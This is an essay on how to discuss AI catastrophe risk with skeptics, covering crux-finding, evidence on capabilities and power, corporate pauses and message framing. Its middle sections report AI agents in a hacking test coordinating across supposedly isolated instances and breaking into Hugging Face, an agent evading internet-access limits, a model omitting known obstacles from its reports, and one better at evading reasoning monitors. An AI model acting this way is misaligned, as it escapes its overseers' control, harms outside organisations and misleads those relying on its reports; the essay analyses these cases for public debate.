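Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of doom at about 50% by 2040, uses a fixed list. He calls it the Doom Train. Each stop is a reason to get off before reaching the conclusion that AI is likely to destroy us, and he asks guests how likely they think each reason is to be right. The usual version has eleven stops:

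1. AGI isn't coming soon.
2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence.
3. AI won't be a physical threat.
4. Intelligence makes a mind morally good.
5. People will develop AI safely.
6. AI's abilities will grow at a manageable pace.
7. AI won't try to conquer the universe.
8. People can solve the problem of aligning superintelligence.
9. Once they have solved it, we will have peace.
10. A misaligned superintelligence will spare us.
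11. The case for AI doom rests on bad reasoning.

Doom Debates also has a version with 83 stops, which is too many for a casual conversation. Shapira took a live audience through the shorter list in June 2025 and, according to his own episode listing, was still using it in February 2026, first with the streamer Destiny and then with some of Destiny's fans.

In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (July 2025), Shapira went through the list with Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University who started with an estimate of 3%. Robins gave most of the stops a low probability. They disagreed most about the idea that intelligence makes a mind good, which Robins put at 30%, though he said Shapira could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%.

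But the stops didn't explain Robins's 3%. They left him at 38%, according to the Doom Debates summary of the episode. He then cut that to 3% because past predictions of doom have failed, superforecasters think we will be fine, and AI insiders and government officials don't seem very worried. He and Shapira spent about as long on these three reasons as on all eleven stops. Robins ended at 8%, after they argued about whether insiders know something the rest of us don't.

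Robins's largest doubt was about whose judgment to trust. Only the last stop on the list is close to that doubt, and someone who went through the list without asking for a total at the end could easily have missed it. Shapira warns against multiplying the stops as if they were independent.

A fixed list suits someone who knows the argument and has agreed to go through it. It covers doubts they might not think to mention, and it makes different people's answers easy to compare. Shapira acknowledges in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that guests almost never change their minds. One reason may be that they are defending their views in front of an audience. Samin's approach is better for a friend, a relative or a taxi driver who never asked for a debate, and for anyone new to the subject. Anna can combine the two by letting Ben lead the conversation and checking near the end which items on the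 list haven't come up.

### One skeptic's account

Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre tried a format somewhere between these two in 2024. Both work on AI safety, and Tyre had been the main developer of a CFAR class on finding one's own cruxes. They advertised for 30- to 60-minute conversations with people who had heard some of the arguments and used ChatGPT, but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity. They planned to explain briefly why they were worried, leave room for objections, and then talk about whatever seemed most relevant.

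One skeptic who answered wrote about the call in the blog post *AI Safety* and thought the format was great. Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and listened to the reactions. They seemed to want to know which premises sound implausible to people who haven't thought deeply about them. The skeptic generally agreed with their description of the world today.

Much of the conversation was about how well groups work together. The skeptic doubted that an AI could do much better than existing groups of people, such as companies, and expected AIs to have the same trouble cooperating that people do. But the post says this might be wrong, because AIs might read each other's memories directly, communicate faster and share goals.

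The skeptic was still skeptical afterward, but the doubt about coordination turned out to be years old. According to the post, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet against the idea of an intelligence explosion had strongly influenced the skeptic's early thinking, particularly about problems of coordination. Ladish and Tyre couldn't have answered such a long-held argument with general remarks about how clever AI will be.

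The skeptic later read an introduction to AGI safety by the researcher Richard Ngo and could say exactly which claims were hard to accept. One was that superintelligent AI is possible in principle, because many of the limits on human brains would restrict AIs much less. The skeptic expected that thinking 100 times faster would make them more capable, but had no idea how much more. Anna would learn a lot from such a precise objection.

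The skeptic probably still misunderstood one point after the call. They wrote that arguments for AI risk seem to rely on a kind of consciousness unlike ours, which is nearly impossible to imagine. The four-step argument requires an AI to have abilities and goals, but doesn't require it to have experiences. Restating works in both directions, so Ladish and Tyre might have caught the misunderstanding by asking the skeptic to explain *their* argument back to them.

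The skeptic also admitted to having hardly thought about the philosophy involved and to relying on expert consensus. For someone like that, as for Robins, the crux may be what well-informed people believe, and answering the arguments one by one may achieve very little.

### Isn't this evangelism?

This approach may remind a skeptic of a missionary's visit. In both cases, someone warns that the world could end because of a power nobody can see yet, asks what is holding you back, and has a practiced response to whatever you say. Street epistemology makes the comparison more awkward, because Boghossian meant its patient questions to weaken people's faith, and they could also help someone spread a new one.

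The resemblance gives the listener a fair reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the warning is false, any more than a hidden motive would. People have heard many predictions of the end of the world, and all of them so far have been wrong. Losing an argument to a practiced speaker is weak evidence that the speaker is right, because practiced speakers often win when they are wrong. Even if Ben can't answer Anna tonight, he may be right to keep his estimate until he has had time to check what she said.

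Some people who worry about AI risk invite the complaint. Samin writes that "our side can win only because the truth is on our side". He means it as an argument for honesty, since he thinks the other side could afford to produce better misleading arguments. But a missionary could say the same thing, and it is hard to be curious about what Ben sees if you have already decided he is wrong.

*How to persuade people, ethically* (Sasi, 2025) advises understanding people before persuading them, caring more about the truth than about winning, and staying open-minded. Nearly everyone believes they already do this, so it helps if Anna shows Ben that she does. She can start by saying, "I'm worried about this, and I'd like to know why you aren't." She can also tell him what would lower her estimate of the risk before asking what would raise his.

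Then she has to be willing to change her estimate. Suppose Ben points out how many people would have to approve the payments before an AI could rent a data center, and she hadn't thought of that. If she lowers her figure for the power step from 0.5 to 0.3, her total falls from 9% to 5.4%, and she should tell him so. She shouldn't lower it just to be gracious, or in the hope that he will concede something in return. That would make her estimate less honest, and Ben would learn nothing from it.

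If Anna has had twenty of these conversations and hasn't changed her mind on any point, she should wonder whether she has been listening. She is unlikely to have been right about everything from the start.

### When to stop

Sabien says double crux may be the wrong tool when there isn't much time, when the question doesn't matter much, or when the relationship is strained. A family dinner can easily meet two of these conditions. If Ben asks to talk about something else, Anna should agree.

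Samin says that in a conversation "you should never be in a cycle". Repeating a point can be fine, for instance if the listener lacked some background the first time. But if Anna has made the same point three times and Ben has given the same reply each time, either one of them hasn't understood the other or Anna's point isn't as good as she thinks. Samin suggests pausing to work out which it is, then trying a different approach.

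It is also time to stop when the two of them reach a question that talking can't answer. A commenter on Sabien's chapter compares some double crux sessions to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, and searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should be reading a book about surgery. Robins had already lowered one of his estimates because of something he read. Three weeks before the debate, he put the chance that AI would be aligned by default at 40%, and he cut it to 15% after reading a paper from the AI company Anthropic about misaligned AI agents.

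Robins also told Shapira that before settling on a lower figure for the idea that intelligence makes a mind good, he would want to talk to someone who strongly believes it. Anna should encourage that. If she gives Ben something to read, she should include the best skeptical essay she knows as well as the one that convinced her.

If Ben makes an argument she can't answer, she should say so and think it over later, instead of immediately looking for another way to reach the same conclusion.

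## What can be said to each underlying belief?

Once Anna knows which belief Ben's doubt depends on, she needs a useful response to it. Much of the best evidence is only weeks old, so anyone who learned the arguments a year ago should look up the latest evidence before using them. Ben has a good answer to nearly every point, and Anna will do better if she knows those answers beforehand.

### AI won't become that capable, or not soon

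The best-known evidence comes from METR, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's time horizon. It measures how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works, since the AI is usually several times faster than a person. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, and that most jobs are messier than its tasks.

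In May 2026 METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later presented METR's November results, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

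METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Even worried forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of passing 40. Within weeks, a model came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Forty hours is about a working week, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

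ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether an AI can work out the rules and aim of small, unfamiliar games by trying things, without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best AI scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting it to the games, which carries forward only the notes the AI chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also keeps its earlier reasoning. Anna should give both scores, because Ben will quickly find the lower one if she leaves it out.

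ARC Prize's organizers think even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed in September that Astra is AGI, the newspaper *Expansión* reported.

Ben's best reply is that AI companies train their models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks use the same kind of task. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, too. In a September interview with the French magazine *Alliancy*, Yann LeCun went further and called language models "not a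 viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he was doubting one method, and AI companies could find another.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case for slower progress, using figures from real work inside AI companies. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he estimates that the longest tasks AI can finish four times out of five are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

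Part of that gap arises because METR times newcomers, and someone who knows a project may be as much as ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close a fourfold gap in about seven months, so the size of the gap matters less than whether it is closing. Naam says it is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

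Anna can answer with data from the same company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that its agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, complete without help:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So at this lower level of reliability, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Anna and Naam can both be right if AI is improving quickly at hard tasks but only slowly becoming dependable at easy ones.

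Some dangers require a more reliable AI than others. Software that fails half the time is unusable in a hospital but useful to a hacker, who loses little when an attempt fails. But an AI hiding something from its overseers might give itself away with its first mistake. So Ben can accept every number in the table and still say AI is nowhere near able to carry out a long, secret plan.

He can also cite *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, which the panel thinks is 80% likely. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anna doesn't need to dispute the date. Someone who is 35 today will be 59 in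 2050, so "not soon" still means within a working life.

All the dates could be wrong if AI has started to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on November 5 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

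Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR. OpenAI measured itself in a similar way and found only a small increase, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, but admits that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

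More charts may not settle this. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Nobody has such a scale for AI. Anna and Ben will learn more by picking a task that matters to both of them, such as designing a useful experiment, and writing down when each expects an AI to do it.

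### Intelligence doesn't give power

This is Ben's own doubt, and he has a strong case when it comes to physical work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine leading language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in total in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. To do without people, an AI would have to run mines and power stations, which is harder than these household chores.

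Some of this clumsiness comes from the way people connect the AI to the robot. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With new control software and no change to the model, it succeeded in all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. It would be rash to conclude that robots can't improve quickly, or that they will soon be able to run power stations.

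For now, an AI needs people to keep the electricity on, and Ben can say that this gives people a veto. It does make extinction in the near future less likely, since an AI that killed everyone would soon lose power when the generators broke down. It is weaker protection against a loss of control, because those in power can depend on people without giving them a veto, as kings usually did with farmers.

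Computer security is the area where ability comes closest to power, because an AI doesn't need a body to break into a computer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, a step above High on its scale of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had pictured a single superintelligence facing organized humanity alone, but in this attack hundreds of agents, all far from superintelligent, acted together.

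A high score on a hacking test doesn't show that an AI could control events. Criminal gangs break into companies every week, but this doesn't put them in power. Their victims restore the data from backups, banks block the payments, and the police sometimes step in. A test that ends when the AI gets in doesn't measure whether it could keep what it had taken once people fought back. Anna can say that a gang has a few dozen members who need sleep and fear prison, while an AI can run thousands of copies. Ben can reply that defenders will have thousands of copies too.

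We don't yet know which side gains more from AI, and new evidence is arriving quickly. Around the start of December 2026, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi connects this with recent advances in code-breaking and warns that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering. But he says the situation wasn't yet clear, so Anna shouldn't build an argument on it.

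Ben might find it easier to say what *would* count as evidence. If an AI got into a company's accounts, used the money to hire people, and was still paying them a month after the company noticed, his 0.01 would be hard to defend.

### A tool has no goals of its own

Clara said earlier that her phone doesn't mind when she turns it off. Before Anna answers, they should agree on what "goal" means. A chess program feels nothing about winning, but its opponent should still expect it to take an undefended queen. The argument for AI risk only requires systems to have goals in this thin sense, meaning that they reliably act toward some result and adjust when something gets in the way.

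The attack on Hugging Face is the most discussed example. Mother Jones describes it as a case of AI putting a good score ahead of what its designers wanted. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack a real company. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu.

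Gebru and Bender (2026) reject this reading in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, have long criticized AI companies' claims. They argue that the hacking cases result from poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame for the company's failures onto the product.

Skeptics are right about who was responsible, but poor containment doesn't explain why the agents went where they did once they got out. A skeptic can reasonably answer that the agents were taking a hacking test and hacked the wrong target by mistake, which doesn't show that they had developed a desire to break into systems.

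Anna can accept most of this. The agents' goal seems to have come from their test, much as the supermarket AI's came from the word "profit". This is a small but real example of step three. She can also use it to answer the common objection that nobody would design an AI to want such things, because nobody designed these agents to want them. But the incident is no evidence that the agents cared about anything beyond the test, such as their own survival, so she would be claiming more than METR found if she told Ben that AI has already "tried to escape".

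Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating such a test with a harmless copy of the outside world. They would vary whether the instructions clearly forbid leaving the test area and whether leaving would improve the score. If agents stay inside once they have a clear rule, the original test was badly designed. If they break the rule only when leaving improves the score, they are pursuing the score against their instructions. Gebru and Bender could still object to the word "goal", but they and Anna would predict the same behavior from the agents.

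Some evidence comes from areas other than hacking. OpenAI says in its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In 2022, Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI that leaves things out of a one-page memo to its overseers. Ordinary employees do this too, usually because they want the report to look good, not because they are planning to seize power.

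### Companies and governments will stop it

A skeptic who said in 2022 that companies would stop was guessing, but by late 2026 there were several cases of it. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI held back part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Live Science attributes to safety concerns.

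These decisions must have cost a lot of money, and the parliamentarian who trusted company boards could reasonably feel vindicated. OpenAI also increased its documented working time on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after newspapers reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the date as November 17 and says OpenAI charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. It was the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated High for the ability to improve AI. OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and that in some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

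Ben can compare OpenAI's pauses to an airline grounding a plane, fixing the fault and flying it again. Anna can say that the pauses lasted weeks and that a more capable model followed. Both descriptions are accurate, but Ben and Anna disagree about whether OpenAI fixed the problem, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its technical report on the incident. So the victim knew about the attack before the company whose agents had probably carried it out, and a board can't stop something it hasn't heard about. On the other hand, someone noticed within days, the agents were caught, and OpenAI changed its plans, which is roughly what people who expect us to learn from smaller failures would predict.

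All the best-known stops followed an incident or a bad test result. We have little idea what a company would do if its staff merely suspected a problem while the product was earning billions and a rival was about to release something better. The companies seem to worry about this too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down and has since set out what he thinks legislation should contain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published a measure of its own progress and that Sam Altman hopes companies can agree on common limits. People who ask for common limits probably doubt that they can hold back alone for long. But Ben can take the same requests as a sign that the limits are coming.

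Outside checks are still weak. Anthropic decides what METR sees and what it may publish, and has promised six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the METR report's co-authors during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's new rules would require someone in that position to step aside. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, though Congress and several states are working on rules for auditing AI.

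If Ben relies on governments, Anna can ask him which official would find out about a problem first, and from whom. He may well have a good answer for another incident like July's, but a good answer is harder to give for an AI whose overseers have seen nothing wrong.

### Predictions of doom always fail, and long arguments mislead

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose Ben has a list of 100 predictions that the world would end, all of them wrong. A simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened yet, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one to the successes and two to the attempts:

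(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.0098, or about 1%

So if every past prediction has failed, the starting estimate is low, but not zero. Ben would need about 550 failed predictions to reach his 0.18% by this rule alone.

Next he has to ask how much the evidence about AI should move him. Suppose he thinks that what we now see, such as rapid progress and agents that attack the wrong target, is ten times more likely if the warning is right than if it is wrong. His starting odds are 1 to 101, so the new odds are 10 to 101:

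10 / (10 + 101) = 0.09, or 9%

That happens to be Anna's figure. If he thinks the evidence is equally likely either way, he stays at 1%. Most prophets of doom also thought they had evidence, so he has good reason to be strict about the factor of ten. But he has to estimate that factor from the evidence itself, not from the list of failures.

Another flaw in the list is that past predictions of human extinction must all have failed, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be left to count them if one had come true. Warnings about disasters that people can survive are a fairer comparison, and their record is mixed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. But virologists warned about a pandemic for years before 2020, and engineers knew before Katrina that a big hurricane could flood New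 Orleans. Ben should ask which group the AI warnings resemble. They come from specialists, as the pandemic warnings did, but an AI takeover, unlike a pandemic, has never happened before, even on a small scale.

Some of the warnings now have dates, so we can score them. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself in November when he saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which disaster strikes within six months, killing very many people or overthrowing the government. Mother Jones calls such a date an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. Say Anna gives a 10% chance that we live in such a world, and that disaster would then have a 50% chance of coming by May. If nothing happens by May, the chance that we live in that world should fall to:

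(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.053, or 5.3%

If spring passed without the disaster, her figure would fall by nearly half. That wouldn't show that Christiano had been foolish, because even if the danger were real, there was an even chance that the disaster wouldn't happen by then. But if he and others repeat the warning every six months and nothing ever happens, Ben will be entitled to stop listening.

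Ben is right that each step in a long argument adds a place to go wrong. The best response is to replace steps with observations where possible. When Gates interviewed researchers in 2022, the claim that an AI might pursue a score in ways its makers would hate was mostly theoretical. Real cases now support that step, though people dispute what they show. No such cases support the claim that an AI could hold on to power against human resistance, and Anna should admit that this part of her case is still theoretical.

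Ben's alternative may depend on just as many steps. One of the concerned forecasters pointed out that survival can also require many things to go right.

### It's hype, it hides present harms, or China makes restraint pointless

These three objections often arrive together, and they concern motives, priorities and remedies, not the size of the risk.

People who suspect hype have good reason to. Anthropic invited METR to review its data while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that its models are improving at double speed would probably help the share price. The company also withheld the evidence that would let anyone else check. Gebru and Bender make a similar complaint about AI's recent results in mathematics, saying the results were less original than they looked.

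The sensible response is to trust the companies less and look for evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty. Hugging Face had no reason to invent a break-in, and ARC Prize ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra. Results that embarrass a company deserve more trust than results that flatter it, and OpenAI has published some of both. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology would rather look at market indicators than listen to insiders. Market indicators are a reasonable way to judge how much money AI will make, but a poor way to judge the chance of extinction, because investors who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they were right.

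Anna and Ben can agree that AI companies should publish their data. If Ben thinks the companies are exaggerating, he should want this as much as Anna does. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, and Cotra, who is much more worried than he is, also wants far more and better evidence.

Someone who puts present harms first may not dispute the risk at all. Researchers have tested by experiment whether talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. Anna shouldn't argue that extinction is worse, because the other person knows that. They may doubt that anyone can do anything useful about it yet, which Anna would need to discuss separately. Some measures would serve both causes. Making AI companies legally liable for damage their agents do to other people's computers would address Gebru and Bender's complaint about responsibility and give the companies a reason to test more carefully.

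"China will build it anyway" is the easiest of the three beliefs to examine with a question. Anna can ask, "If China agreed to slow down, and we could check that it did, would you want us to slow down too?" Someone who says yes already takes the risk seriously and doubts only that an agreement is possible, so Anna can talk with them about inspections and data centers. Someone who says no has a reason for doubt other than China.

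The appeal to China also assumes that whoever builds very capable AI first will control it. If nobody can control it, there is no advantage in building it first. But Ben has a good reply: a careless Chinese company could cause the same disaster while careful American ones paused, so America slowing down by itself might achieve very little. Anna should grant him that. His point is a reason to seek an agreement or to get further ahead in safety research, and it makes the danger look larger.

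## How does framing change the conversation?

Anna now has a reply to each of Ben's beliefs, but she can phrase each one in many ways. She could tell him there is a 9% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, or a 91% chance that it doesn't. The two claims are the same, but he would probably find the first more worrying. Framing means choosing which aspect, example, messenger or wording to put first without changing the claim. People who talk about AI risk for a living disagree about how to frame it. Most of their evidence comes from surveys and anecdotes, and hardly any comes from one-on-one conversations.

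### Who makes the claim?

García Martínez compares two ways to open a meeting with a lawmaker. One is to say, "AI poses an extinction risk." The lawmaker then asks "How so?", and García Martínez, a stranger from a campaign group, has to defend the whole argument at once before she has explained how AI works.

Or she could start, as she usually does, with the statement on extinction that scientists and company heads signed in 2023. She hands the lawmaker the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates, and explains who the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Some lawmakers say "Oh, there's even Bill Gates" as they read down the list.

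This opening makes a claim about a document, which anyone can check in a minute. A lawmaker who thinks the danger is nonsense has to explain why Hinton signed, so part of the burden of proof moves from her to the lawmaker. She adds that the signatures surprised her too and made her wonder what was behind them, which brings the conversation back to reasons. If the lawmaker suspects hype, she points out that Hinton quit Google to speak about the risks, and that some AI company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

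A third of the lawmakers she met backed her campaign, but she didn't test the two openings on comparable groups, so we can't tell how much the names helped.

A list of signatures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign. Even a skeptic who calls 1% a high risk, as one of the forecasters did, could honestly sign it. Ben can also name experts on his side, such as LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. A survey is better evidence than a petition because it also counts the people who disagree. Anna could cite the AI Impacts survey, as long as she mentions that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less.

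Citing names can get Ben to listen, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain power over events, which is the step he doubts. It would be more likely to persuade someone like Liam Robins, whose estimate depended heavily on what insiders believe.

### Present harms or future ones?

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, recounts a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some people who worry about doomsday also start with today's risks, because they find that listeners accept these more easily.

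Suppose Anna is talking to an engineer who writes software for spacecraft. She can begin by describing an AI that finds a loophole in its instructions, or one that works in every test and then fails in the field. The engineer deals with similar faults at work and knows that nobody launches a system they can't trust. The engineer may realize, before Anna says so, that the same faults would matter far more in a far more powerful system. This opening also avoids the stock replies many people have to anything that sounds like science fiction. People who use this approach with engineers report very little resistance, but the evidence is only anecdotal, and engineers at a startup in a hurry may be less receptive than people who build spacecraft.

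For everyone else, the Center for AI Safety similarly recommends treating worries about unemployment as worries about losing control over one's own life, a small version of humanity losing control. That link is rather loose, since people who lose jobs to software usually lose them through an employer's decision.

The obvious objection is that the listener may never consider the main claim. The engineer can agree with everything Anna says, make the spacecraft safer, and still think that no AI could threaten humanity. If the engineer replies that people will learn from the small failures, Anna has to answer with the argument she had put off.

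Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, provide the best quantitative evidence for starting with concerns from people's daily lives. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

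This measures what moves people to act, which may differ from what they believe. A parent can think extinction is likely and still sign the petition about children first. The format also compares messages with each other, so the least compelling of four may still be fairly compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

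Trippenbach and colleagues say the extinction framing did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and care less about dangers that don't affect their own lives. But their test can't distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that many people consider extinction unlikely, and a skeptic would add that they may be right.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

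If *Nature*'s editors were right, Anna would do harm just by raising the subject of extinction, because it would draw attention away from biased algorithms and fake news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their hypotheses and plans beforehand.

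Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

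Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

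One result in the second experiment went the other way. Headlines about extinction lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they corrected for this, and the drop then just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a fair summary, though weaker than the paper's title.

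Anna can tell a worried listener that hearing about extinction probably won't make anyone stop caring about deepfakes, but she can't say that the distraction argument has been refuted. Participants in the experiments saw a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has limited time and must choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is where many critics see the problem. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, talk of extinction could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, concerns only AI that doesn't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms, all of which Anna can easily avoid.

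### How blunt should Anna be?

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks most people who fear AI talk about it too timidly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so if you act as though your belief is shameful, they will treat it that way.

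He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might wipe us out, starting in perhaps three years.

Soares also points to the praise his book received before publication. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. People who dislike a book don't usually send the author a blurb, so endorsements are weak evidence about the average reader, but they do show that a blunt message doesn't repel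 everyone outside the field.

A better test would compare blunt and cautious versions of the same case, but nobody seems to have run one. The closest example is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Soares had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too cautious, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto fits both views.

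One critic, commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, says a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and wonders who would have switched to supporting it. The critic also thinks politicians have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved. If so, AI's improvement would explain the friendly dinner just as well as courage does.

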